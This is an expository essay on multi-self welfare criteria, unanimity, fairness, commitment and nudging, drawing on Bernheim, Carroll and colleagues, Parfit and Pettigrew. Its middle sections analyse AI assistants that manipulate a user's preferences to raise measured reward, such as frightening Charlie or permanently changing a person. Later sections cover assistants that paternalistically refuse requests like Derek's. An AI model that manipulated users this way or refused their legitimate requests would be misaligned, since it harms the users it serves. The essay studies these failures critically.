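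A weaker result covers partial disagreement. If all ten people show the endowment effect for just one of the five goods, and their preferences are otherwise standard, the efficient set normally has 18 dimensions.

This indecision differs from inaction, which the unanimity rule often leads to. A criterion is indecisive when too many options are efficient, whereas the rule leads to inaction when too few options improve on the baseline. In the example of Ann and Ben, a council that requires only efficiency may divide the permits however it likes, but one that also requires a unanimous improvement on the present division must keep that division.

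### How much disagreement there is in practice

Bernheim and Rangel replied to an earlier version of Mandler's paper that the number of dimensions didn't trouble them. They prove that as a person's choices approach those of a consistent chooser, the efficient set shrinks towards the standard one. It can shrink without losing dimensions, just as a thin strip has as many dimensions as the square that contains it. If Ann and Ben would both buy at 5.9 and sell at 6.1, the car outside Ben's window would raise his offer to 6.9, and Ann would accept because that is above her selling price. Mandler's theorem therefore shows that small distortions may need no correction, but how small they must be depends on how much people's frames disagree.

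In *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bouacida and Martin (2021) tested two cautious criteria of this kind on laboratory and field data. For most individuals, they found little ambiguity about what to select from each menu. An earlier version of the paper found that Bernheim and Rangel's approach gives no clear guidance for most hypothetical patterns of demand but makes tight predictions for most observed ones, so real people are evidently less erratic than the theory allows. This is good evidence that the criterion can guide decisions about one person, but it doesn't answer Mandler's question about groups, where a disagreement too small to matter for one person may still block a correction.

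In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim discusses which default pension contribution is best. American workers tend to stay at whatever contribution their employer sets by default, as if changing it were extremely costly. Most explanations imply that this apparent cost would nearly vanish in other frames. The best default still depended only slightly on which frame was used to judge welfare, because only workers who leave the default incur the cost, and those workers behave as if it were fairly low.

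Mandler points out that comparisons between frames would remove the indecision, because an analyst could then combine each person's frames into a single ranking. Without such comparisons, the analyst can still reduce the indecision by counting fewer choices.

### Setting aside mistaken choices

If fewer choices count, fewer can conflict, so the relation ranks at least as many pairs as before. Bernheim and Rangel considered letting the person say which of her choices should count. But her answer is another choice made in a particular frame, and she might answer differently in a different one. They also considered following what she chooses most often, but that depends on how one counts frames, and she may think most clearly in a rare one.

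Bernheim and Rangel preferred to exclude choices in which the person misperceived her options. In 2016, Bernheim made this the first of two steps. The second is to apply the unambiguous choice relation to the remaining choices. He also justified the approach differently. He doubts that people contain several selves, or even one settled set of preferences, and thinks they construct a judgement each time they need one. So when a person chooses differently under two frames, she may have no underlying true preference.

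For Bernheim, a choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood her options, judged against the information available to her, and would have chosen another option without that misunderstanding. In his example, Norma can take a red box of apples or a yellow box of pears. She has looked inside both, but she misremembers and takes the yellow box, expecting bananas. If she would take the red box after looking again, her choice was a mistake. If she prefers pears to apples, she chose correctly for the wrong reason. The test avoids a common circularity, in which economists identify mistakes by comparing choices with true preferences and infer true preferences from choices that aren't mistakes.

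Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi used this approach to evaluate financial education. Two equivalent assets might be described differently, one as 10 dollars growing at 6 per cent a day for 15 days and the other as 24 dollars in 15 days. Suppose a man would pay 15 dollars for the first and 18 for the second. The difference alone doesn't show which price is wrong. If he also fails a test on compound interest, there is reason to discard the first price and keep the second. By that measure, he could lose up to 3 dollars by refusing the first asset at a price between 15 and 18 dollars. The researchers found that teaching people about compound interest improved their knowledge but not, overall, the quality of their decisions. People responded to the motivational parts of the course rather than to its substance.

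Bernheim applies the test strictly. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that shoppers buy less when price tags include sales tax, and they treated purchases made without such tags as mistaken. Bernheim objects that shoppers leaving the store knew what the taxes were. Unless shoppers forget the tax while choosing, the change in tags may lead them to weigh the same facts differently, in which case both choices should count.

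The test would also separate Bob from Diana, even though their scores are identical. If believing Bob misreads evidence in front of him, the test excludes his choices and the assistant should follow natural Bob. Tired Diana knows what a workout involves, so both her selves remain, and the criterion doesn't settle whether to nudge her. The man who believes in a useless food supplement is harder to classify. He has never seen the trial results his assistant has, so his belief may fit all the information available to him.

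Critics of this approach, including the economist Robert Sugden, object that it reintroduces outside judgement. Bernheim's theorem shows that once the analyst has decided which choices to include, the unambiguous choice relation is the only one that has no cycles, respects every unambiguous choice and never ranks an included choice as inferior. Any outside judgement must therefore enter earlier, when the analyst describes the options and selects the choices.

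Choices made through inattention are the difficult case. An American who looks the wrong way and steps into London traffic probably knows that British cars drive on the left. Bernheim still calls this a mistake, because the pedestrian wasn't thinking of it. But everyone ignores most of what they know most of the time, so someone has to decide which neglected facts matter. Thoma (2020) credits the orthodox practice of inferring preferences from choices with humility about what is in other people's interests. An economist who discards some of those choices gives up part of that humility. The judgement is still narrower than deciding what is good for someone, since an economist can establish that Norma forgot what was in the box without any view on whether pears are better than apples.

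### Fairness among people with several selves

Efficiency allows very unequal divisions, but requiring fairness as well might narrow the choice. In *Fairness for multi-self agents*, Bade and Segal-Halevi (2023) study when a division of goods can be both efficient and fair according to every self of every person. An earlier version, *Fair and Efficient Division Among Families* (2018), studies families whose members share everything the family receives. The mathematics is the same because a person's selves also share everything the person receives.

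The least demanding standard is the fair-share guarantee, under which every self must like its share at least as much as an equal split. This is the unanimity rule with the equal split as the baseline. An efficient division that meets this standard always exists. One way to find one is to maximize the smallest gain any self gets over the equal split, breaking ties by the next smallest gain, and so on.

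A division is envy-free if no self prefers another person's share. With two people, an efficient fair-share division is also envy-free if preferences favour mixtures. If one of Ann's selves preferred Ben's share to hers, that self would also prefer a half-and-half mixture of the two shares. But that mixture is the equal split, which none of her selves prefers to what she has.

With three people, there may be no efficient division without envy. Suppose Ann has one self that strongly favours apples and another that strongly favours pears. Ben and Carl each have one self, with tastes between those extremes but different from each other. If Ben's share differs from Ann's, it must contain more of one fruit and less of the other, since otherwise whoever had less would envy the other. If Ben is content with, say, more apples and fewer pears than Ann, her apple-loving self envies him. So to avoid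 envy, Ben's share must be the same as Ann's, and by the same argument so must Carl's. But Ben and Carl would then have equal shares and different tastes, so both could gain by swapping some fruit, and the division isn't efficient.

Even when an efficient division without envy exists, people who trade from equal budgets may not reach it. In one example, three people divide three units of each of two goods. Two of them have one self each, with opposite tastes, and the third has two selves, one with each of those tastes.

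| Person | Good 1 | Good 2 | Cost at equal prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours good 2 | 0.65 | 1.31 | 1.96 |
| Favours good 1 | 1.31 | 0.65 | 1.96 |
| Has both tastes | 1.04 | 1.04 | 2.08 |

The person with two selves needs a budget about 6 per cent larger than the others'. With an equal budget, at least one of her selves would envy the person who shares its taste and can spend everything on it. The larger budget compensates her for internal conflict, but it would also give people a reason to claim that they have conflicting selves.

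A third standard, egalitarian equivalence, requires a single reference bundle that every self of every person considers exactly as good as that person's share. This can conflict with efficiency even with only two people. If each person's two selves have different enough tastes, the only share that both selves consider exactly as good as the reference bundle is the bundle itself. Both people must then receive identical shares, which is inefficient if they could gain by trading.

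Bade and Segal-Halevi get a more positive result by weakening freedom from envy. They require only that each person envies nobody under at least one way of combining that person's selves into a single ranking. If every self strictly prefers mixtures and can always gain from some small change, some efficient division meets this condition and gives every self its fair share. Ann's apple-loving self may still envy Ben, as long as her other self prefers Ann's share to Ben's.

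## How an action that every self opposes can be chosen

The problems so far have come from disagreement between selves, but a rule that adds up scores from different selves can also choose an action that every self ranks below doing nothing. The unanimity rule can produce a similar-looking result when every self wants a plan but each resists its own part in it. An assistant should drop the action in the first case, but may have good reason to finish the plan in the second.

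### A total that rises while every self loses

Carroll and colleagues construct an example with two selves and two actions. At the next step, the person is her influenced self if the assistant influences her and her initial self if it does nothing.

| Self | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Initial self | 5 | 0 |
| Influenced self | 25 | 20 |

Both selves prefer inaction by five points at every step. The problem is therefore not normatively ambiguous, and the unanimity rule does nothing.

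Real-time reward, under which each self scores only its own steps, gives a different answer. Over three steps, inaction earns 5 + 5 + 5 = 15. If the assistant instead influences her twice and then stops, the initial self scores the first step at 0, and the influenced self scores the other two at 20 and 25. The total is 45, the most any policy can earn.

| Who scores the three steps | Do nothing | Influence twice, then stop |
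|---|---|---|
| The initial self | 15 | 5 |
| The influenced self | 75 | 65 |
| Whichever self exists at the time | 15 | 45 |

The gain comes entirely from the change in which self does the scoring. The influenced self scores everything 20 points higher than the initial self does, so the real-time total is the initial self's total plus 20 for each step at which the influenced self exists. For the second plan, that is 5 + 40. Each act of influence loses five points, whichever self scores it, and adds 20 at the next step. A bonus of only four points would not have made up for the loss, and the assistant would have left her alone. But the size of the bonus doesn't affect what either self prefers.

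The plan at least ends with the assistant stopping. An assistant that planned three steps ahead and replanned after every step would never stop, because each new plan would begin with influence.

The reward gained after a permanent change can outweigh almost any initial penalty. Suppose both selves score the act of permanently changing her at −1,000. An assistant maximising real-time reward will still change her if it plans at least 52 steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for irreversible changes between two reward functions, when the outcome of every action is certain. If the changed person can earn a higher average reward than the unchanged person ever could, an assistant maximising real-time reward will make the change when it plans far enough ahead.

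Besides real-time reward, final reward is the only one of the eight objectives that goes wrong in the 5-and-25 example. Under final reward, the last self scores every step, so the assistant does nothing for two steps and influences her at the third. The influenced self then looks back and awards 25 + 25 + 20 = 70, though it would have given 75 to a life without influence. Under the other six objectives, the assistant does best by doing nothing. Under both real-time and final reward, the assistant's actions determine which self does the scoring.

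### Whether higher scores make her better off

A defender of real-time reward could say that the person ends up with more reward. She spends two of the three steps in a state where everything is worth 20 extra points, and if points measure how well her life is going, that outweighs a few disliked actions. Carroll and colleagues raise this defence and reply that it depends on comparing the initial self's points with the influenced self's, and that the person should have the final say on such comparisons. Her reward functions should already reflect her judgement, and the trade is a bad one according to both.

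How good the reply is depends on what the 20 points represent. Suppose flattery makes a man cheerful, which leads him to rate everything higher, but he would prefer an evening without flattery whatever his mood. The assistant has then raised his ratings without benefiting him. A method that infers rewards from his choices could not detect the bonus, since adding 20 points to every option changes no choice. Any estimate of the bonus would come from the method's assumptions.

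The defence is stronger if the points represent happiness. An unpleasant treatment might lift someone's depression and make everything afterwards more enjoyable. But we would then expect the recovered self to be glad of the treatment and score it above doing nothing, so the selves would no longer all oppose it. For them all to oppose it, we have to imagine a woman who is much happier, knows why, and still wishes the assistant had left her alone. Someone who thinks that only felt happiness matters could insist that she is wrong, but most other people would probably hesitate to overrule her.

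The reply assumes that the selves have taken the change into account. Reward functions in this model score situations and actions. They cannot directly score a change from one reward function to another, which Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation. This matters little here because influence always produces the influenced self, so the score for the action can include an opinion of the change. In a messier case, all the selves might dislike an action only because their scores leave out what they think of its effect on them.

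### Unpopular choices that produce agreement

Groups can end up in a similar position. Parkes and Procaccia (2013), in *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*, model a group that makes a series of choices while its members' rankings change. Their main example is MoveOn, a US online campaigning organisation with more than five million members. When it takes up a cause, its members' preferences usually shift, and this affects which cause it should take up next. In the model, a member's chance of adopting a new ranking depends on their current ranking and the group's latest choice.

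The designer also sets a reward, which could be one point each time the group picks an option that would beat each of the others in a majority vote, since a campaign is stronger when its members are united. Later points count for less than earlier ones.

Suppose three friends use such a system to choose what to do each week.

| Friend | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | hike | film | museum | meeting |
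| Sam | film | museum | hike | meeting |
| Tess | museum | hike | film | meeting |

Two of the three prefer the hike to the film, two prefer the film to the museum, and two prefer the museum to the hike. No option beats all the others, so the system earns nothing whatever it picks. Everyone's last choice is a long meeting about what to do. Suppose the meeting would make all three prefer hiking permanently, while the outings change nobody's mind. If each week counts for 90 per cent of the week before, holding the meeting at once earns 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 points, and never holding it earns none. The best policy therefore starts with the meeting, even though everyone ranks it last.

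Parkes and Procaccia would forbid this. They write that MoveOn's members would be outraged if the organisation backed one cause when they all preferred another. In each situation, they rule out any option if every member prefers the same alternative to it, and then find the policy with the highest reward that uses only the remaining options.

They also show that this is practical to compute when there are few options and few types of member. Ten members who each rank three causes can produce about 60 million combinations of rankings. If all ten respond to events in the same way, only the number of members who hold each ranking matters, which leaves 3,003 cases to consider.

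Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, think the restriction goes too far. They argue that a policy that aims at long-run welfare should often choose an option that everyone likes less today if it probably leads to a much better future. They allow that the restriction may suit a series of votes.

The friends' rankings don't settle who is right, because they cover only this week's activity. Perhaps all three would happily sit through one meeting to end the weekly argument, in which case forbidding the meeting would be short-sighted. But Sam currently ranks hiking below both the film and the museum, so a lifetime of hikes will please him only because the meeting changes his mind.

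The criterion that Kulkarni and Neth propose does not distinguish between these possibilities. It adds up the utilities that members have at each step, and it discounts later steps. For a group of one, this is discounted real-time reward. Applied to the initial and influenced selves, it recommends influence forever if each step counts for more than a quarter as much as the step before. The better future may therefore be better only according to people the policy has changed.

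Their own axioms make this result look arbitrary. They derive the sum of utilities from several conditions, including that adding a constant to one member's utilities must not change how the group ranks its options. The influenced self's utilities are the initial self's plus 20. Over time, this constant is the only reason to influence her, even though the axiom makes it irrelevant within a single choice.

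The axioms also allow any transformation of the reward that keeps each step's options in order. We could replace 0, 5, 20 and 25 with 0, 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and still satisfy every axiom. If each step counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, endless influence beats inaction by 180 to 50 with the original numbers but loses by about 46 to 50 with the new ones.

### Plans that every self wants and each resists

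Asking the selves about complete plans is one way to tell a bad action from an unwelcome part of a good plan. Both selves in the 5-and-25 example reject every plan that includes influence. In other cases, all the selves want the whole plan, and resistance appears only when one of them has to act.

Suppose a woman could write a family history in three chapters, one a year. Writing a chapter takes 3 points from that year's self and gives 2 points to each of her other two selves.

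| Who writes | Self 1 | Self 2 | Self 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self 1 | −3 | 2 | 2 |
| Selves 1 and 2 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every self gains 1 point if all three write. But each opposes writing its own chapter, because writing lowers its score by 3 points whatever the others do. If the other two write, for example, it gains 4 points by not writing.

The unanimity rule compares complete plans with the baseline, so it chooses all three chapters. A plan with one or two chapters leaves the writers below zero, and they veto it. If the designer applied the same test to one chapter at a time, the self whose turn it was to write would veto each one, and the book would never exist. The physiotherapy plan described earlier is a more extreme case, since every self dislikes its first week.

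With $n$ selves, a cost $c$ to the one who acts and a benefit $b$ to each of the others, everyone gains from the full plan when

$$(n-1)\,b>c.$$

With these payoffs, two selves would each lose one point, three would each gain one, and ten would each gain 15. More selves make agreement easier here because each one brings a contribution as well as a veto. Adding a self to the designer's list brings only another veto, so it can never enlarge the set of unanimous improvements.

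A free rider enjoys a shared benefit and leaves the work to others. In a 1985 article, Jon Elster compared free riding with weakness of will. By that comparison, a woman who skips her chapter every year treats her other selves much as a free rider treats his neighbours. Derek Parfit discussed the same structure in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He called a theory collectively self-defeating if everyone who follows it successfully does worse, by the theory's own standard, than if nobody had followed it. He extended the idea to one person at different times. If each of the woman's selves does what is best for itself, all three get 0 when they could each have had 1.

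Selves are less able than neighbours to solve this problem. Neighbours who meet every week can respond to a shirker by shirking in turn, but each self acts only once, and nobody can punish self 1 for failing to write a chapter.

Starting such a plan and abandoning it can also be worse than never starting. After the first chapter, the totals are −3, 2 and 2 if the work stops and 1, 1 and 1 if it continues. Both remaining selves would rather stop, which leaves self 1 with the whole loss. *Internalities and Paternalism* (Rasmusen, 2012) gives an example in which a half-finished plan leaves everyone worse off. Smith has a dog and would prefer a cat, while Jones has a cat and would prefer a dog, so both would gain from a swap. But if Smith sends over his dog and Jones keeps the cat, Smith has no pet and Jones has two that fight.

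### How many selves it takes

Economists who study people with inconsistent plans often judge the results by what the first self wanted. Critics call this arbitrary, since it holds all the later selves to the wishes of one that no longer exists. Caliendo and Findley reply that when there are enough selves, the later ones also prefer the first self's plan to what would otherwise happen.

The fruit tree from the start of this account is one of the paper's two models. Each self foresees what the later selves will do but cannot bind them, so without help everyone eats the fruit unripe. The same thing would happen if an assistant did nothing, so the comparison uses the unanimity rule's usual baseline.

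Let unripe fruit be worth 1 and ripe fruit $v$, let each self count later eating at a fraction $\beta$, and let there be $n$ dates after the planting. If everyone waits, the self at the first date gives up 1 now for $\beta v$ later, and she gains $\beta(v-1)$ from each of the $n-2$ fruits that come after hers. She prefers the plan when

$$(n-2)\,\beta(v-1)>1-\beta v.$$

Only the first self might object to the plan, because every later self starts with a ripe fruit that her predecessor left. With only two dates, no later fruits make up for the first self's sacrifice, so she always objects. Adding dates leaves her sacrifice unchanged but increases what she gains from later selves' patience. If the tree lived forever, she would therefore accept the plan however little she cared about the future. The table shows how many dates the plan needs for her to accept it.

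| Weight on later eating | Ripe fruit twice as good | Ripe fruit a third better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 29 |

In the earlier example with three dates, the first self to face a fruit wanted an exception for herself, but her successor would veto it. The successor has reason to accept the original plan because she inherits a ripe fruit. Without one, she would be giving up 1 now for 0.8 later.

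In the other model, the selves eat a cake over several dates. Each extra mouthful on a given date is worth less than the one before. Suppose there are four dates and each self values eating on other dates half as much as eating on its own. The planner, who orders the cake the day before it arrives, wants equal slices. Without commitment, the earlier selves take more.

| Date | The planner's slices | Without commitment |
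|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 40% |
| 2 | 25% | 30% |
| 3 | 25% | 20% |
| 4 | 25% | 10% |

All the selves prefer equal slices, even the one who would have had 40 per cent, because she cares somewhat about the later slices and the last two would otherwise be very small. Her margin is only about a third of one per cent of the cake, and with only three dates she would object to equal slices.

The number of dates the plan needs also depends on how much the selves care about the past. If they count earlier eating in full, four dates are too few and the plan needs eight. With only four, the second self counts the 40 per cent slice already eaten as well as her own 30 per cent, and prefers the original division. Caliendo and Findley try a range of assumptions for this version of the cake, and the minimum lies between four and nine dates.

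Commitment can benefit some selves much more than others. In a version with seven dates and a slightly different discount pattern, the first eater would give up 0.85 per cent of the cake for commitment. The last would give up 6.6 per cent if she values past eating and nearly 34 per cent if she doesn't.

If every self cared only about its own eating, the selves could never all accept a change to the slices, however many selves there were, because any change would take something from a self that got nothing it valued in return. The models also assume that each self correctly predicts its successors. Caliendo and Findley leave out people who wrongly expect to be patient tomorrow, because it is unclear how to measure the welfare of a self that is mistaken about its own future. That is a large omission, since such people presumably need help most.

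### Paying a smoker to stop

In the fruit and cake models, the plan itself compensates each self for its sacrifice. Rasmusen considers a case in which the plan may not do this, so someone has to add a payment. A man lives for three periods, 0, 1 and 2, with the same income in each. In period 1 he can smoke, which raises his utility by one unit in that period and lowers it by $\alpha$ units in period 2, where $\alpha > 1$. A unit of money is worth a unit of utility. He can save at an interest rate $r$ but cannot borrow, and he is impatient enough to save nothing.

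Suppose smoking gives self 1 a pleasure of 1 and causes self 2 a harm of 2, the interest rate is 10 per cent, and self 1 weights the next period at 0.4. Self 1 smokes because he counts the harm as only 0.8. A ban would make self 2 better off by 2 but self 1 worse off by 0.2, so self 1 would veto it.

Now suppose the government bans smoking, takes 1 unit from self 2 and gives self 1 its value one period earlier, about 0.91. Self 2 still has a net gain of 1. Self 1 loses the pleasure of smoking, receives 0.91 and counts self 2's gain at 0.4, so he comes out 0.31 ahead. Self 0 does nothing, but he gains 0.28 if he counts period 1 at 0.4 and period 2 at 0.32. All three prefer the ban with the payment to no ban.

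If self 1 counts the next period at $w$, the smallest payment from self 2 that he will accept is

$$P=\frac{(1+r)(1-w\alpha)}{1-w(1+r)}.$$

In the example this is about 0.39, and self 2 would pay up to 2. A payment that suits both exists whenever $\alpha>1+r$, so the harm must exceed the pleasure plus one period's interest. The result holds even if self 0 and self 1 weigh period 2 against period 1 in the same way, so it doesn't require the man to be inconsistent about time.

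This requires that he cannot borrow. If he could, self 0 would borrow against all his future income and spend it, leaving self 2 nothing to pay with.

The payment from self 2 also fails if self 1 cares enough about his future to save. He has then already divided his money between himself and self 2 as he thinks best, so he gains nothing by taking some back. Rasmusen points out that he refuses the deal because he cares so much about his future self, who then gets the disease. Self 0 may still be able to pay him to stop, but only if the man gives extra weight to whatever is immediate, since otherwise self 0 would agree with self 1 about smoking.

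The ban with a payment is therefore a unanimous improvement only for someone who would borrow if he could, will have enough income later to pay, and does himself more harm than the interest rate makes up for. Many young smokers may fit that description, but a middle-aged smoker with a pension plan probably doesn't.

### Who must be able to commit

Knowing that a plan would benefit every self is of little use if nobody can carry it through. In the family history, selves 2 and 3 must be unable to back out. If they were certain to write provided that self 1 did, self 1 would write willingly, since it would get 1 instead of 0. Their writing must depend on self 1's, because if they were going to write regardless, self 1 would skip its chapter and get 4. Similarly, in the fruit tree case, the self at the first date waits willingly if her successor will wait only when she does, and otherwise eats.

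The smoker needs someone who can bind two of his selves. Self 1 could take the money and smoke anyway, and self 2 has no reason to pay once self 1 has abstained. Selves 1 and 2 never meet, so in Rasmusen's model the government has to arrange the exchange through a ban, a tax and a subsidy. Rasmusen also mentions a voluntary scheme that Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla proposed in 2004. A person would buy a licence that exposed his future self to high cigarette taxes but also entitled that self to a lump sum large enough to leave that self better off overall. The state would still enforce the arrangement.

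Limiting a self's freedom can make that self better off. Rasmusen describes someone who saves nothing because her next self would spend any savings and leave nothing for the self after that. The next self might welcome a limit on her spending, since without one she inherits no savings.

An AI assistant could take the government's role only if the person couldn't switch it off, because in the second year the self whose turn it is to write would gain by doing so. Even if the assistant can hold her to the plan, and apart from whether that would be paternalistic, it has to be right about the totals. From the outside, a woman who resists her chapter looks much like one who resists influence that none of her selves wants. The assistant can tell them apart only by estimating how each self scores the complete plan, including selves that don't exist yet. If a chapter subtracts 5 points and the assistant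 believes it subtracts 3, the finished book leaves every self a point worse off than no book. Her complaints each year were the best evidence of the mistake.

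## When unanimity among selves is paternalistic

An assistant that calculates every self's total score correctly can still treat the person badly. Paternalism means overriding or refusing what someone now wants, for that person's own good. The unanimity rule gives limited protection against it, because the present self can veto the assistant's actions but isn't entitled to its help. The assistant may therefore commit paternalism by refusal, turning down a request for the sake of a self the person might later become. It may also commit paternalism by approval, doing something the person never asked for because every self's scores imply approval, and her life may then feel worse to her than before.

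### Derek, who wants to be a poet

In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapted from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life and score each step of it at −10. This later Derek would rather the assistant had left him alone, so he vetoes any plan to help, however highly the present Derek scores being a poet.

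Carroll and colleagues think this is the right result. They contrast it with an assistant that maximises Derek's initial reward by making him a poet and encouraging him to remain one long after he has come to hate it. They find it undesirable to keep someone permanently dissatisfied for the sake of a goal he no longer has.

That is a good reason not to encourage Derek forever, but a weaker reason not to help him start. The assistant could help him begin, then stop helping as soon as he asked. The unanimity rule forbids this too, because the unhappy poet would rather have had no poetry than a year of it.

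Unanimity forbids helping even when disappointment is unlikely. Suppose nine in ten people who start out like Derek come to love a poet's life, and one in ten comes to hate it. The poet who hates it is one of the selves Derek could become, so he has a veto. He scores a poet's life at −10 a step, even in the futures where Derek would love it. Unanimity would also forbid helping someone emigrate or train as a doctor, since some people regret each of these. A friend with doubts about Derek's plan would probably tell him so once and then help.

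One could reply that refusing to help Derek is different from stopping him, since he can still write poetry on his own. But if he relies on the assistant for all his writing, applications and correspondence, its refusal may come close to a ban. It is also hard to argue that the refusal corrects a mistake, because Derek already accepts that poetry may make him unhappy and wants to be a poet anyway. The assistant acts as though his possible later unhappiness settled the matter. Still, if he does become an unhappy poet, that later self will have to live with the decision.

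Alice, who asked for help with healthy eating and later wanted fast food, is in a similar position. If doing nothing means placing no order, earlier Alice vetoes the order and the assistant refuses. This time the refusal at least follows an instruction Alice gave. But the unanimity rule doesn't take that instruction into account, so the assistant would also refuse if earlier Alice had merely disliked burgers.

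### Charlie, whom the assistant frightens

Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. His assistant can convince him that he ought to drink three or four by making him anxious about dehydration. If he then aims for three, he drinks two, which is what he originally wanted.

Charlie's scores have two parts, one for missing his target and one for worrying about it. Before the assistant does anything, he misses his target by one and scores his day at −1. Calm Charlie would score a day with two units at 0. But Charlie drinks two units only after he becomes anxious and raises his target to three, and anxious Charlie scores that day at −5.

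To see how every self can approve of this, suppose each unit short of the target subtracts 1 point, and anxiety subtracts another 4 from anxious Charlie's score.

| Self | Charlie drinks one unit | Charlie drinks two units |
|---|---|---|
| Calm Charlie, who wants two | −1 | 0 |
| Anxious Charlie, who wants three | −6 | −5 |

Each self gains a point from the extra water, and so would a still more anxious Charlie who wanted four units. Frightening him is therefore a unanimous improvement, which is why his is the only one of the five test cases where the unanimity rule recommends action. Yet his real-time total, the score he gives his day as he lives it, falls from −1 to −5. The reverse happened in the earlier example, where every self lost from being influenced while the real-time total rose.

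Anxiety doesn't affect either self's preference, because neither compares a calm life with an anxious one. Anxious Charlie subtracts 4 points for anxiety from both columns. Calm Charlie subtracts nothing from either because he isn't anxious, even though he could get the second unit only by becoming anxious. If he also counted the 4 points of anxiety he was about to acquire, he would score the plan at −4 and inaction at −1, and would veto the plan.

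One could therefore blame the scores rather than the rule. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions evaluate a change of reward function directly, which would give calm Charlie a way to object. This would solve the problem if the assistant could find out how much he minds. But the assistant can't learn how Charlie feels about being frightened by asking him how much water he wants or by watching him drink.

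Carroll and colleagues themselves call the example a little implausible, but a doctor who frightens a patient about smoking does something similar, and many patients are later grateful. The doctor, however, usually explains the danger, and the patient can ask whether it is real.

### Tests for a legitimate nudge

Governments face the same problem when they nudge people. Customers tend to pick what they see first, so a library café might list its healthier dishes first. Supporters of nudging usually want to help people reach goals they already have. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, calls this "means paternalism", as opposed to "ends paternalism", which promotes goals that the government considers better than people's own.

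Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed judging a nudge by whether it would leave the people it affects better off, "as judged by themselves". The test is hypothetical. The government imagines what a person would say if she had all the relevant evidence, plenty of time and no lapses of reasoning. Pettigrew points out that it should ask whether she would be glad that someone nudged her, as well as whether she would be glad of her choice, because some people would rather make their own mistakes.

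The imagined person has to be rational, and people disagree about what that involves. Suppose a nudge would raise someone's monthly pension contribution from £140 to £200, and he objects because he cares very little about his retired self. If caring so little is irrational, the imagined version of him lacks that attitude and approves of the nudge; otherwise he still objects. Pettigrew thinks the government should nearly always use the person's own view of what is rational, unless that view rests on misleading evidence.

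L. A. Paul and Sunstein then raised the problem mentioned earlier, that a nudge can make a person approve of it by changing what they value. (Carroll and colleagues credit Paul and Sunstein with the test itself, but by Pettigrew's account the two were criticising it.) Suppose a man prefers to remain childless, and the government nudges him into adopting. He bonds with the child and is glad of the nudge. The nudge passes the test, even though it pushed him towards something he didn't want and changed his values.

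His gladness is weak evidence that the choice was good. Pettigrew borrows a case from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman to show this. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, her child will face no such risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has, won't wish she had had a different one, and will be glad of her choice, but that later gladness is a bad reason not to wait.

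Requiring approval both before and after would rule out the nudge, because the man didn't want to adopt beforehand. Pettigrew uses two versions of the adoption case to argue that this repair isn't enough either. Each number below is a local utility, Pettigrew's term for the value a person places on a whole life according to his values at one time.

| Case | Life he values | Before | Afterwards, if he adopts | Afterwards, if he doesn't |
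|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy parent | Parent | 8 | 128 | 8 |
| Happy parent | Childless | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Unhappy parent | Parent | 128 | 12 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent | Childless | 120 | 8 | 120 |

The unhappy parent wants to adopt beforehand, prefers it by 12 to 8 once he has adopted, and would slightly regret not adopting. A nudge towards adoption therefore passes the test before and after. But it takes him from a life he would have valued at 120 to one he values at 12. Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong to nudge him towards adopting.

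### Local and global utilities

Pettigrew keeps the idea of asking before and after, but changes the question. When someone makes a choice, he argues, the present self decides on behalf of all the selves that make up the person. It should therefore use a global utility, which is a weighted average of the local utilities:

$$G(o)=\sum_k w_k\,u_k(o)$$

Here $o$ is a possible life, $k$ runs over the selves that exist in that life, $u_k(o)$ is the value self $k$ places on it, and $w_k$ is the weight that the deciding self gives to self $k$. The weights add up to 1.

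Suppose the man gives his present self three times as much weight as his later self. In the happy case, adopting is worth $\tfrac34\times8+\tfrac14\times128=38$, and remaining childless is worth 12. In the unhappy case, adopting is worth $\tfrac34\times128+\tfrac14\times12=99$, and remaining childless is worth 120. If he later gives the extra weight to the self he has become, adopting is worth 98 in the happy case and 41 in the unhappy case, so he reaches the same verdicts. The nudge is legitimate only in the happy case.

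These verdicts depend on comparing the selves' numbers, but not much on the exact weights. Beforehand, the happy parent favours adopting as long as his later self gets more than about 3 per cent of the weight, and the unhappy parent opposes it if his later self gets more than about 7 per cent. But if the unhappy parent just scores more harshly now, so that his 12 and 8 mean what 120 and 80 would have meant before, adopting scores 126 and the verdict reverses. Anyone who rejects comparisons between selves has no reason to think that the unhappy parent's life got worse.

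Carroll and colleagues regard their condition as extending Pettigrew's test from one nudge to multi-step plans. But their condition uses each self's scores separately, and this difference reverses the verdict in both of Pettigrew's cases.

| Test | Happy parent | Unhappy parent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval afterwards | passes | passes |
| Approval before and after, local utilities | fails | passes |
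| Approval before and after, global utilities | passes | fails |
| Unanimous improvement | fails | passes |

The condition therefore generalises the version with local utilities, which Pettigrew rejects. The tests differ in who judges the alternative. Under the unanimity rule, the unhappy parent compares his life with a childless one, which he scores at 8. Pettigrew leaves out that score because nobody who remains childless has the unhappy parent's outlook.

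Like the unhappy parent, Charlie ends up worse off by his own account at the time, even though every self approves. If we treat his daily scores as scores for the two lives and give calm Charlie three-quarters of the weight, the plan to frighten him is worth $\tfrac34\times0+\tfrac14\times(-5)=-1.25$, against −1 for leaving him alone. The plan would fail Pettigrew's test if anxious Charlie got more than a fifth of the weight.

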